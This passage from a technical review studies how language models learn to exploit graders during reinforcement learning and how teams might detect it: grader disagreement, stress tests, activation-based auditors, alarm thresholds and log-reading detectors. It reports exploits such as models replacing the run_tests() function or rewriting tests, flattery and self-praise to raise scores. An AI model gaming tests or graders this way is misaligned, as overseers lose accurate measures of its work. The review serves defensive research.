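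The panel is not ground truth either. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on a fixed set of answers, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights passes and fails equally. The strong training grader scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 on medicine and 75 on science. The weak grader trailed the others by about five points on these ordinary answers, and the gap grew much larger after a model had trained against it.

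Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 of the wrong credits into three kinds. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. In 35%, the grader inferred something that wasn't in the answer, and in the remaining 29% it accepted content that was only loosely related. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix was similar for both and hardly changed during training. Because the errors were common from the start, the study provides little evidence about an exploit that begins at a rate of one in a thousand.

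Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a single stronger judge. On medical questions, the gap between the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's grew from 29 to 44 points. Nearly all of the disagreement was in one direction, since the training judge rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that the stronger judge accepted. A team can therefore reduce noise by counting only the cases that the training judge passes and the stronger judge fails. Late in training, the gap averaged 40 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 50 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, so a threshold set on one could be wrong for the other.

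A gold judge whose errors change with the model's style could explain the divergence, but a fixed bias can't. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately biasing the judges, so they knew what the bias was, and they still saw the training score climb while the unbiased score levelled off or fell.

### Flaws that several graders share

Graders that use the same rubric can all miss a flaw in it. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the strong grader, the panel of three models preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. It found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

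About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% required the judge to check for errors or unwanted content. The model could therefore score higher by adding material, whether or not it was right. Comparing one grader's verdicts with and without the rubric revealed this problem, which a comparison of two graders who both used the rubric would have missed, however strong the second grader was.

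Researchers first studied this kind of problem with reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans and trained other reward models to imitate it. Optimizing against an imitation raised the gold score at first, then lowered it. This rise and fall happened over a shorter distance from the starting model with best-of-n sampling than with reinforcement learning, but the relationship between the imitation's score and the gold score was similar for both methods.

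This offers some reason to apply reinforcement learning results about score gaps to best-of-n filtering, as long as a team compares runs at the same training score rather than the same step. However, the study selected answers without retraining on them in rounds. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) has since added the amount of human preference data to such laws. Its formula closely fits results for both best-of-n and another optimization method, with R² values of 97% to 99%. Such a law could help a team decide how far to optimize, but it describes average quality and can't identify a particular exploit.

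One way to reduce exploitation of a reward model is to train several and combine their scores. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) tested this in reinforcement learning and in reranking of sampled answers. Ensembles reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, because all the members shared some errors. They worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Shared errors also limit the use of disagreement as a warning sign. The spread between members' scores can reveal an answer that is unusual in a way that affects them differently, but it stays small for an exploit that they all reward.

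Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need or made them more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that put several scoring heads on one shared network, train small add-on modules, or average the parameters of several reward models. Averaging parameters produces a single model that gives one score, so there is no disagreement to monitor, even if the model is harder to exploit.

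For language-model judges, several recent studies have measured how often errors coincide. They use the effective number of independent judges,

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges amounted to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, and even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time. More judges would hardly help, because with this correlation the effective number can't exceed 2.6.

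Some of those shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions, since the reference was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But Kohli got a similar figure, 2.0, on choices between two model responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes from 21 combinations of models and prompts on an online shopping task. Errors correlated at 0.53 between graders from the same model family and 0.34 between graders from different families, so choosing a second grader from another family helped somewhat.

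Disagreement between graders may be a less useful warning sign when the graders are the strongest models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses. Each chose the better response about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. These figures imply that a second leading model would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes.

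Smaller open models made quite different mistakes from leading models, with an average correlation of only 0.07, but they were right on only 66% of the pairs. By the same arithmetic, a small model would catch about 55% of a leading model's mistakes but disagree with it on roughly 35% of all pairs, compared with 6.5% for a second leading model. The small model would probably make a worse alarm, despite its greater independence, because it would raise so many false disputes.

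These figures describe ordinary errors, and exploits may behave differently because training searches for the flaws of one grader. Some evidence suggests that graders can share exploits too. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the much newer Qwen3.6-35B-A3B usually accepted a lone opening brace. If their acceptances were independent, a team that trained against the older model and checked with the newer one would find that the newer model rejected only about 15% of the braces the older one had accepted.

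### Rewriting the answer to test the grader

The Evaluator Stress Test looks for exploits by changing an answer's format or wording and grading it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, apply it to language-model judges as follows:

1. They make five versions of the answer with the same content in a different format, for example with paragraphs instead of bullets.
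2. They make five more that keep the format but paraphrase the content or extract its key information.
3. They calculate the average drop in the judge's score from the format changes, F, and from the content changes, C.
4. They flag the answer if G = F/(F + C + ε) is above 0.6, where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

In an example of honest improvement, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was 0.35. In an example of exploitation, the judge gave 8.2 out of 10 and human raters gave 5.1. F was 0.31 and C was −0.12, so rewriting the content raised the score. The formula then gives a G of 1.6, although Akter and colleagues describe G as lying between 0 and 1, which is true only if neither average is negative.

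It's also unclear why C should be large for honest work. The rewritten versions have to keep the original meaning, so a good judge should score a good answer and its paraphrase about equally. F and C would then both be close to zero, and small random differences could determine whether G passed the threshold.

For language models, Akter and colleagues report a precision of 74.2% (the share of flagged answers that were exploits) and a recall of 78.6% (the share of exploits that were flagged), using 1,200 response pairs with human labels. Those figures match the result for one task, summaries graded by GPT-4. Other tables in the paper put the overall precision at 71.7% and the recall at 75.2%. The results come from a system that combines the stress test with two other detectors.

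The corresponding figures for reinforcement learning in games and simulated robots are 78.4% and 81.7%. They provide little support for rewriting answers. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported identical figures for six detectors without a stress test. Two of the six compare the training reward with the true objective, so they need a gold check.

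The combined system classified individual answers somewhat better than either measure of disagreement. Its F1 score was 0.73, compared with 0.66 for disagreement between judges and 0.69 for disagreement within an ensemble of reward models. The stress test alone found 76% of exploits that depended on format but only 12% to 18% of those that did not, such as invented citations, confident falsehoods and flattery. The combined system caught over 70% of these, mainly by tracking the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores.

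Akter and colleagues say that their system gives a median warning of three checkpoints, measured from the first alarm to the point where humans prefer the model's answers less than half the time. That decline can come long after the exploit first appears, so the exploit could already be common when the system raises its first alarm.

The example they describe in detail relies on human scores, not on the stress test. During training against GPT-4, the correlation between its scores and human scores fell from 0.84 at the first of ten checkpoints to 0.61 at the last. The detector raised an alarm at checkpoint 4, and at checkpoint 3 with another judge. Both alarms are retrospective, because their procedure for live monitoring reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them. They also assume the procedure needs no more human labels after calibration, although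 the correlation can't be updated without them.

The detector's error rates make it better suited to the selected set than to raw samples. Exploits made up about 17% of the labelled answers, and the detector wrongly flagged 6.2% of the honest ones. If only 1% of answers were exploits and the error rates stayed the same, about eight flags would be wrong for each correct one. Akter and colleagues intervened when the detector flagged more than 10% of a batch, which would require an exploit rate of about 5%. In a best-of-64 loop, exploits reach 5% of the selected set when they make up less than 0.1% of raw samples. By the time they make up 5% of raw samples, they fill 96% of the next selected set.

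### Signals from inside a reward model

A reward model's internal activations can also show that its score is unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's activations on typical answers. The network makes larger errors on unfamiliar answers, so Yu and colleagues subtracted its error from the reward before choosing the best of n answers.

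On school maths problems, accuracy when choosing by reward alone peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples per problem. With the penalty for unfamiliar answers, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 samples. The reward was actively misleading on a harder set of reasoning problems unlike those used to train the network. Accuracy there fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with reward alone and ended at 11.0% with the combined score, while choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward ended at 22.1%.

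This is the selection step of a best-of-n round, so a team could use the same penalty to filter training data or flag answers for review. But Yu and colleagues didn't retrain the language model on the selected answers. A team that did so over several rounds would have to decide whether to update the small network. Without updates, genuine improvements may look more and more unfamiliar, but if the team updates the network on each new model's answers, an exploit that has already spread will look typical.

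Another method is to train a detector on exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, a separate study from their work on coding probes. They trained two models against each other. The Hacker learned to find answers that a reward model overrates, and the Auditor, a classifier, learned to recognize such answers from the reward model's activations.

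They then compared 500 genuine answers with 500 exploits that all had high rewards:

| Measure | Average for genuine answers | Average for exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4 judging the text | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Auditor | 0.89 | 0.21 |

The reward model's activations therefore contained information that its score did not. Across flattery, excessive length and coding exploits, the Auditor misclassified between 4% and 9% of genuine answers and between 4% and 9% of exploits. In another test, it ranked genuine answers above exploits in only 82% of comparisons on average. Error rates of 4% to 9% would imply a higher figure on the same data, so the Auditor's accuracy must depend considerably on the test examples.

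The Auditor also worked poorly on unfamiliar kinds of exploit. An Auditor trained on flattery was fairly good at detecting excessive length, and vice versa, ranking 75% to 77% of comparisons correctly. Accuracy fell to between 55% and 62%, where 50% is chance, when only the training or only the test involved coding exploits. An exploit that nobody has thought of might differ just as much from the ones the Auditor was trained on.

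Beigi and colleagues also used the Auditor to reduce the reward for suspected exploits during reinforcement learning. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training led to coding exploits in 56.9% of answers. An ensemble of reward models reduced this to 40.6%, and the Auditor reduced it to 18.4%. They argue that methods based on ensemble disagreement miss exploits when the models in the ensemble learned the same biases from their data. But the Auditor needs the reward model's activations, so a team can't use it with a commercial judge, whose activations it can't access, or with a test suite, which has none.

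Mahmoud and colleagues tried a signal that comes from the model being trained and needs no grader. They let the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric requires. In the medical run with the weak grader, it was smallest at step 250, when the panel's score peaked. With the 14-billion-parameter model, the low point and the panel's peak both came at step 200. With the 32-billion-parameter model, the low point came 75 steps before the panel's peak. A team can recognize a turning point only after later measurements have moved the other way, so most of that 75-step lead could be lost.

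### Warning or confirmation

A widening gap probably gives more warning of some exploits than of others. In the reinforcement learning runs of Beigi and colleagues, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before flattery made them diverge. With excessive length, true performance peaked early and then declined gradually. With coding exploits, the divergence came soonest and most abruptly, so a team waiting for average scores to diverge would have had the least time to respond.

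None of these studies measured the lead time between a rise in disagreement and the onset of a particular exploit. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the panel rejected a growing share of new credits as the training score rose, which suggests the increase began before the panel's own score peaked. But they did not set an alarm threshold, and a decline in average quality comes after the exploit's onset.

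Training in rounds gives a team a better chance of catching an exploit. Even in the best-of-64 example, where the exploit spreads quickly, a team that reads a few disputed answers from the first selected set would probably find the exploit in time to delete it.

In the slower pass/fail example, where the exploit's odds double each round, the exploit makes up 1.6% of selected answers after three rounds. If the second grader rejects the exploit and 6% of honest selected answers, about a fifth of the answers the graders disagree on are exploits. Reading ten of these answers gives a 90% chance of finding at least one exploit, seven rounds before exploits make up half of all outputs.

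Yang et al. and Mahmoud et al. compared graders on separate evaluation questions, averaging over all of the model's answers. Averaging is a sensible way to measure quality, but it makes a rare exploit harder to detect. To find out whether disagreement can give an early warning, researchers would have to run the second grader on the highest-scoring training outputs from the first round onwards, and compare when disagreement first raised an alarm with when the exploit began.

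## From a signal to an alarm: thresholds, false alarms and unnamed exploits

A measurement becomes an alarm once a team decides which value will make them stop and investigate. They have to choose this threshold before training, because anyone who chooses it afterwards can set it so that the alarm would have gone off just before the exploit spread. The team also needs to know how often healthy runs would cross the threshold, which few studies of exploits report.

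### Lead times depend on the definition of onset

Published studies define onset differently, from a five-point rise in an exploit's frequency to its appearance in half of all outputs. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) count a run as lost when exploits outnumber correct answers or the answers degenerate. Wang and colleagues combine two thresholds, and their middle setting requires the exploit to earn a bonus on about a fifth of all outputs.

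The table applies these definitions to the slow pass/fail example, where an exploit starts at 0.1% of outputs, its odds double each round, and honest attempts pass half the time. Suppose an alarm goes off after round 3, when the exploit has reached 0.8%.

| Definition of onset | Onset | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rise of five points (Lyu and colleagues) | Round 6 | 3 rounds |
| Bonus on a fifth of outputs (Wang and colleagues) | Round 8 | 5 rounds |
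| First of two evaluations at 25% (Beigi and colleagues) | Round 9 | 6 rounds |
| More exploits than correct answers (Wong and colleagues) | Round 9 | 6 rounds |
| Half of all outputs (Deng and colleagues) | Round 10 | 7 rounds |

In the best-of-64 example, the choice hardly matters, because the exploit passes the first threshold after one round and all the others after two.

Even within a single run, the choice of thresholds can change the measured onset considerably. Wang and colleagues tried 12 combinations of thresholds on each of their runs. In one run, where the exploit was a fixed three-part format, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443.

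The alarm's lead time also depends on its threshold. Beigi and colleagues' direct questions give a 40-step lead when the alarm is set at a score of 0.35. The lead falls to about 20 steps at 0.55 and grows to more than 60 at 0.15. But an honest model also scores about 0.15, so an alarm set that low would go off in healthy runs too.

Onset also varies by chance between repeats of the same recipe, so the lead time measured in one run could be much longer or shorter in the next. Deng and colleagues' simulator can suggest when to start looking closely, but it doesn't monitor a run in progress.

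### False alarms add up

Suppose a signal crosses its threshold by chance in 5% of healthy rounds. Over ten rounds, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With five independent signals, it is about 92%. Keeping the chance at 5% for the whole run requires a threshold that a single signal crosses in only about 0.5% of healthy rounds, or about 0.1% for each of five signals.

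Most alarms will be false if few runs develop an exploit. Suppose five runs in every 100 develop one and the alarm catches four of them. If the false-alarm rate is 40% per run, the alarm also goes off in 38 of the 95 healthy runs, so fewer than one alarm in ten is real. If the rate is 5%, nearly half of the alarms are real. Flags on single answers have the same problem, so the Evaluator Stress Test's 74% precision would be far lower where exploits are rare.

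It takes many healthy runs to show that an alarm rarely goes off by mistake. If none of ten healthy runs sets it off, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26%. A team would need 59 healthy runs without a false alarm to be 95% sure that the rate is below 5%. Deng and colleagues plan to release step-by-step records of their 325 runs, which would help measure how often an alarm misses an exploit and how much warning it gives. But the model had a loophole in all of those runs, so runs without one would have to come from elsewhere.

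A threshold that works on one kind of data can also fail on another. Wong and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on examples of deceptive answers. They chose thresholds that should have given certain false-alarm rates, then tried the probe on answers to coding problems:

| Intended false-alarm rate | Actual rate on coding answers | Exploits caught |
|---|---|---|
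| 1% | 0.8% | 13% |
| 5% | 9.6% | 51% |
| 10% | 39.7% | 88% |

At the loosest setting, if exploits made up 1% of answers, the probe would raise about 45 false flags for each real one. Wong and colleagues mention a better source of calibration data, the first 15 to 20 steps of the run itself, when exploits are still rare. A fixed threshold is even less useful for a signal whose scale is unreliable, such as EleutherAI's early estimates of exploit rates, which were too low by orders of magnitude.

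### A running total for slow growth

A stricter threshold for each round reduces false alarms, but slow growth can then go unnoticed for longer. A cumulative sum test, a standard method in industrial quality control, partly avoids this by carrying evidence over from one round to the next. Suppose a team reads 1,000 raw answers per round and normally finds one that matches the description of an exploit. It wants to know if the number rises to about three. Each round, it updates a running total:

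1. Add the number of matches found this round.
2. Subtract 2, a value between the normal count and the one the team wants to detect.
3. If the result is negative, set it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm if the total has reached 4.

Counts of 1, 3, 4 and 3 give totals of 0, 1, 3 and 4, so the alarm goes off in the fourth round. A simpler rule that requires five matches in a single round would not have triggered an alarm.

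| | Running total | Five matches in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a false alarm in ten healthy rounds | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Average wait if the exploit becomes three times as common and stays there | 4.4 rounds | 5.4 rounds |

The running total does better on both measures. It has little advantage against an exploit whose odds double each round, since either rule would usually raise an alarm by the third round. These figures assume independent answers. If the matches cluster on a few prompts, both rules will raise more false alarms.

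### Checking between selection and fine-tuning

When takeover needs only two or three rounds, a running total has no time to build up. What matters then is when in the round the team looks. In the best-of-64 example, it has these chances:

| What the team reads | Exploit's share | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| First batch of raw answers | 0.1% | Repair the grader and score the batch again |
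| First selected set, before fine-tuning | 6.2% | Repair the grader, or delete the exploits |
| Raw answers from the new model | 6.2% | Go back to the previous model and repeat the round |
| Second selected set | 98% | Throw out almost the whole set |

Waiting until after fine-tuning doesn't make the exploit easier to see. The team finds it in 6.2% of the new model's answers, the same share as in the selected set, but by then it has to undo a round of training. If fine-tuning copies the data imperfectly, the exploit may even be rarer in the new model's answers than in the selected set.

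Khalifa and colleagues compared early and late remedies for one of the models that had learned to rewrite the tests for their arithmetic puzzles. Deleting the exploits before fine-tuning led to the 78% success rate described earlier. In the other versions, they let the model learn from the contaminated data and intervened during GRPO. These late remedies all kept exploits below 20%, but a strict instruction not to modify the tests drove true success to zero, and a milder one left it near 40%. Lowering the reward for exploits worked better, and true success recovered and kept improving.

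An alarm at this point can have a looser threshold than one that stops a run. If this alarm is false, the team has read some selected answers unnecessarily but lost no training.

### CHERRL, a test with known flaws

To test an alarm for unnamed exploits, researchers need runs in which they know the exploit but don't describe it to the detector. Wang and colleagues designed their runs with rewarded habits for this purpose and call the set-up CHERRL (Controllable Hacking Environment for Rubric-based RL). One judge applies a rubric to give the clean score, and a second adds 0.5 to the training score when it finds the habit. The team trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, testing each of four habits (using particular words, following a fixed format, closing with warm phrases, and self-praise) on both instruction-following tasks and health questions.

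They calculated onset as follows:

1. At each step, they took the average gap between the training score and the clean score. Their thresholds were 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, which correspond to the bonus going to 16%, 20% and 24% of outputs.
2. They took the outputs with a training score of at least 0.99 and used text-matching rules to find the share with the habit. The thresholds were 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%.
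3. They averaged both measures over five steps, including the two before and the two after.
4. For each of the 12 combinations of thresholds, they found the first step at which both measures passed. The most common of these steps is the onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

Applying this definition requires the clean score, the identity of the habit and two later steps, so it can serve as a reference for judging detectors but not as an alarm.

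Wang and colleagues also asked why some habits spread much earlier than others. For the first 60 steps, they calculated an odds ratio, which is above 1 if good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) showed the habit more often than bad ones.

| Task and habit | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, warm closings | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| Health, particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
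| Instructions, particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| Health, self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

Habits that coincided with good answers generally reached onset sooner (the rank correlation between the odds ratio and onset is −0.83). This is consistent with the leakage that Moya and colleagues describe, since training that favours good answers would also reinforce any habit that accompanies them.

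The evidence is weaker than that correlation suggests. Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that the relationship also holds with smaller and larger bonuses. With a bonus of 0.3, the word habit on health questions had a lower odds ratio than the fixed format on instructions (0.79 compared with 0.88), yet it reached onset earlier (step 133 compared with step 316). The order was also wrong with a bonus of 1.0, and with the original bonus it is wrong if the odds ratio covers the first 30 steps instead of 60. The odds ratio may also be confounded, because if good answers and a habit both become more common during those 60 steps, they will seem related even if neither affects the other.

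Once a habit took hold, it usually spread fast. The favoured words went from 20% to 60% of health answers in 18 steps. The fixed format was the exception, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. It was probably harder for the model to produce. When Wang and colleagues asked for it directly, the model got it right in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other habits. A team that gets an alarm at onset may therefore have very little time to act if the exploit is easy to write.

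The exploits also hurt performance. The model scored 42.8 on a health benchmark before training, compared with 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

### Detectors that read the training log

Wang and colleagues then gave several detectors the logs of the six runs that had reached onset. The logs contained the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores at each step, but not the clean scores or the bonuses. The detectors had to identify when exploitation began.

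The team's detector, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, is a language model with tools for reading selected steps, counting phrases and running code. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the exploit might be, then measures it at steps in between to narrow down when it began. The team compared it with Claude Code, a general coding agent, running on various models, and with two monitors that read the reasoning and answers of the model being trained at fixed steps.

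| Detector | Total error (steps) | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 0 of 6 |
| Detection agent with Qwen3.5-397B | 167 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with three Claude models | 269 to 420 | 0 of 6 |
| Reasoning monitor | 217, over three runs | 3 of 6 |
| Reasoning monitor with training scores | 300, over three runs | 3 of 6 |

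The best agent was off by 20 steps on average. Claude Code with the same underlying model was off by 33, so the specialized tools and procedure seem to have helped. The reasoning monitors missed all three health runs, and access to the training scores didn't help.

That comparison is rather unfair to the monitors, though, because they saw only three examples at each of 16 steps, while the agents could search the whole log. When a habit appears in 20% of answers, a sample of three will miss it about half the time. The small sample may therefore explain the failure as much as any weakness in reading a model's reasoning.

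None of these detectors gave a warning during a live run. Wang and colleagues describe the agents' task as offline retrospective detection, and the logs continued long after onset. The agents relied on those later steps because their main technique was to compare late answers with early ones. When the team limited the number of tool calls, the agent often placed onset near the end of the log, where the exploit was most obvious. Even the reasoning monitors, which examined each step separately, kept an early flag only if later steps supported it. An agent that places onset at step 482 of a finished run might therefore not have detected anything at that step while the run was still in progress.

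The contest also provides no false-alarm rate, because it left out the two runs that never reached onset and the runs trained without a bonus. A better test would replay all these logs step by step and record when the detector first raises an alarm. This should be affordable, since analysing a run with the best agent cost about five cents.

Some detectors found roughly the right step but misidentified the exploit. In the health run with warm closings, the two versions of the detection agent blamed padding and excessive length. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet identified the conversational closings and placed onset at exactly step 68, although it was less accurate elsewhere. A team that followed the wrong description would fix a part of the grader that wasn't causing the problem.

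In a round-based loop, a fast-spreading exploit takes over before a detector has enough rounds to compare early and late answers. The detector could instead compare selected answers with rejected ones, starting in the first round. Nobody has tested the detection agent this way.

### What a log can't reveal

Moya and colleagues proved that a monitor can't detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. The detectors could still succeed because they are language models with outside knowledge, such as the fact that self-praise doesn't improve medical advice. An unnamed exploit is easiest to find if it looks odd to a reader with this kind of knowledge, so the detectors might miss a plausible but false medical claim.

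Moya and colleagues also proved that knowing exploits exist isn't enough to identify them. Whatever rule a monitor uses to judge any accepted answer, some assignment of correct and incorrect answers fits the record and makes the monitor wrong at least half the time. Each gold check rules out the assignments that disagree with its result, so after an alarm for an unnamed exploit, a team needs to run gold checks on some answers before it can safely decide what to delete.

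### Removing flagged outputs

Deleting exploits from the training data can fail even when a team identifies every one of them. Wong and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on coding problems with GRPO. The prompt included the name of the function that would evaluate the solution, run_tests(), and the model could replace this function by defining its own. Exploits took over in all ten runs with no countermeasure, and in four of ten runs when the researchers used gold labels to exclude every exploit from the updates.

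The definition of an exploit was too narrow because it covered only answers that replaced the tests and also failed to solve the problem. Answers that replaced the tests but solved the problem stayed in the training data and earned the full reward, so the model kept learning to replace the tests. To prevent this, a filter would have to remove every answer that replaces the tests, including the correct ones.

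This result probably carries over to training in rounds better than most GRPO results do, because an excluded answer has no direct effect on the GRPO update, just as a deleted answer has none on fine-tuning. A correct solution that also replaces the tests would still pass the gold check and stay in the selected set.

The ten runs of each version differed only in their random seed, which mainly changed the order of the problems. If removal fails 40% of the time, three runs would all succeed 22% of the time, so a small trial could make removal look safe.

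When a detector is imperfect, it can help to accept many false alarms. In another experiment by Wong and colleagues, the exploit was to agree with a patient's mistaken suggestion about a medical question. They removed flagged answers using a loose threshold that, in a test before training, caught 75% of exploits but also flagged 48% of other answers. Together with easier training questions, this lowered the exploit rate by 22.4 points, to about the level of a model trained without the loophole, and performance was only slightly worse. The same approach lowered the exploit rate by only 9 points for a model that invented facts in biographies. The detector had caught 68% of exploits in the earlier test but caught only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

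Best-of-n filtering requires a much more sensitive detector. Each round multiplies a rare exploit's share by about n, so a filter based on the detector has to remove more than 1 − 1/n of the copies to stop the exploit from growing, which is 87.5% for best-of-8 and 98.4% for best-of-64. A filter that catches 75% of copies at random would reduce the exploit's share of the first best-of-64 set from 6.2% to 1.6%, but the next two sets would contain about 22% and 98%, so the exploit would take over only one round later than without a filter. If the filter always misses a particular wording, that wording will spread as though there were no filter.

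A signal may lose its value as a warning once it is used to help select the outputs the model learns from, because selection then favours exploits that the signal doesn't flag.

A simple rule, such as the file comparison in the arithmetic puzzles, may be enough to remove every copy of an exploit that a team can describe exactly. When an alarm is raised by an unnamed exploit, the most useful response is to read the flagged answers until someone can write such a rule, then apply the rule to the whole selected set before training continues.
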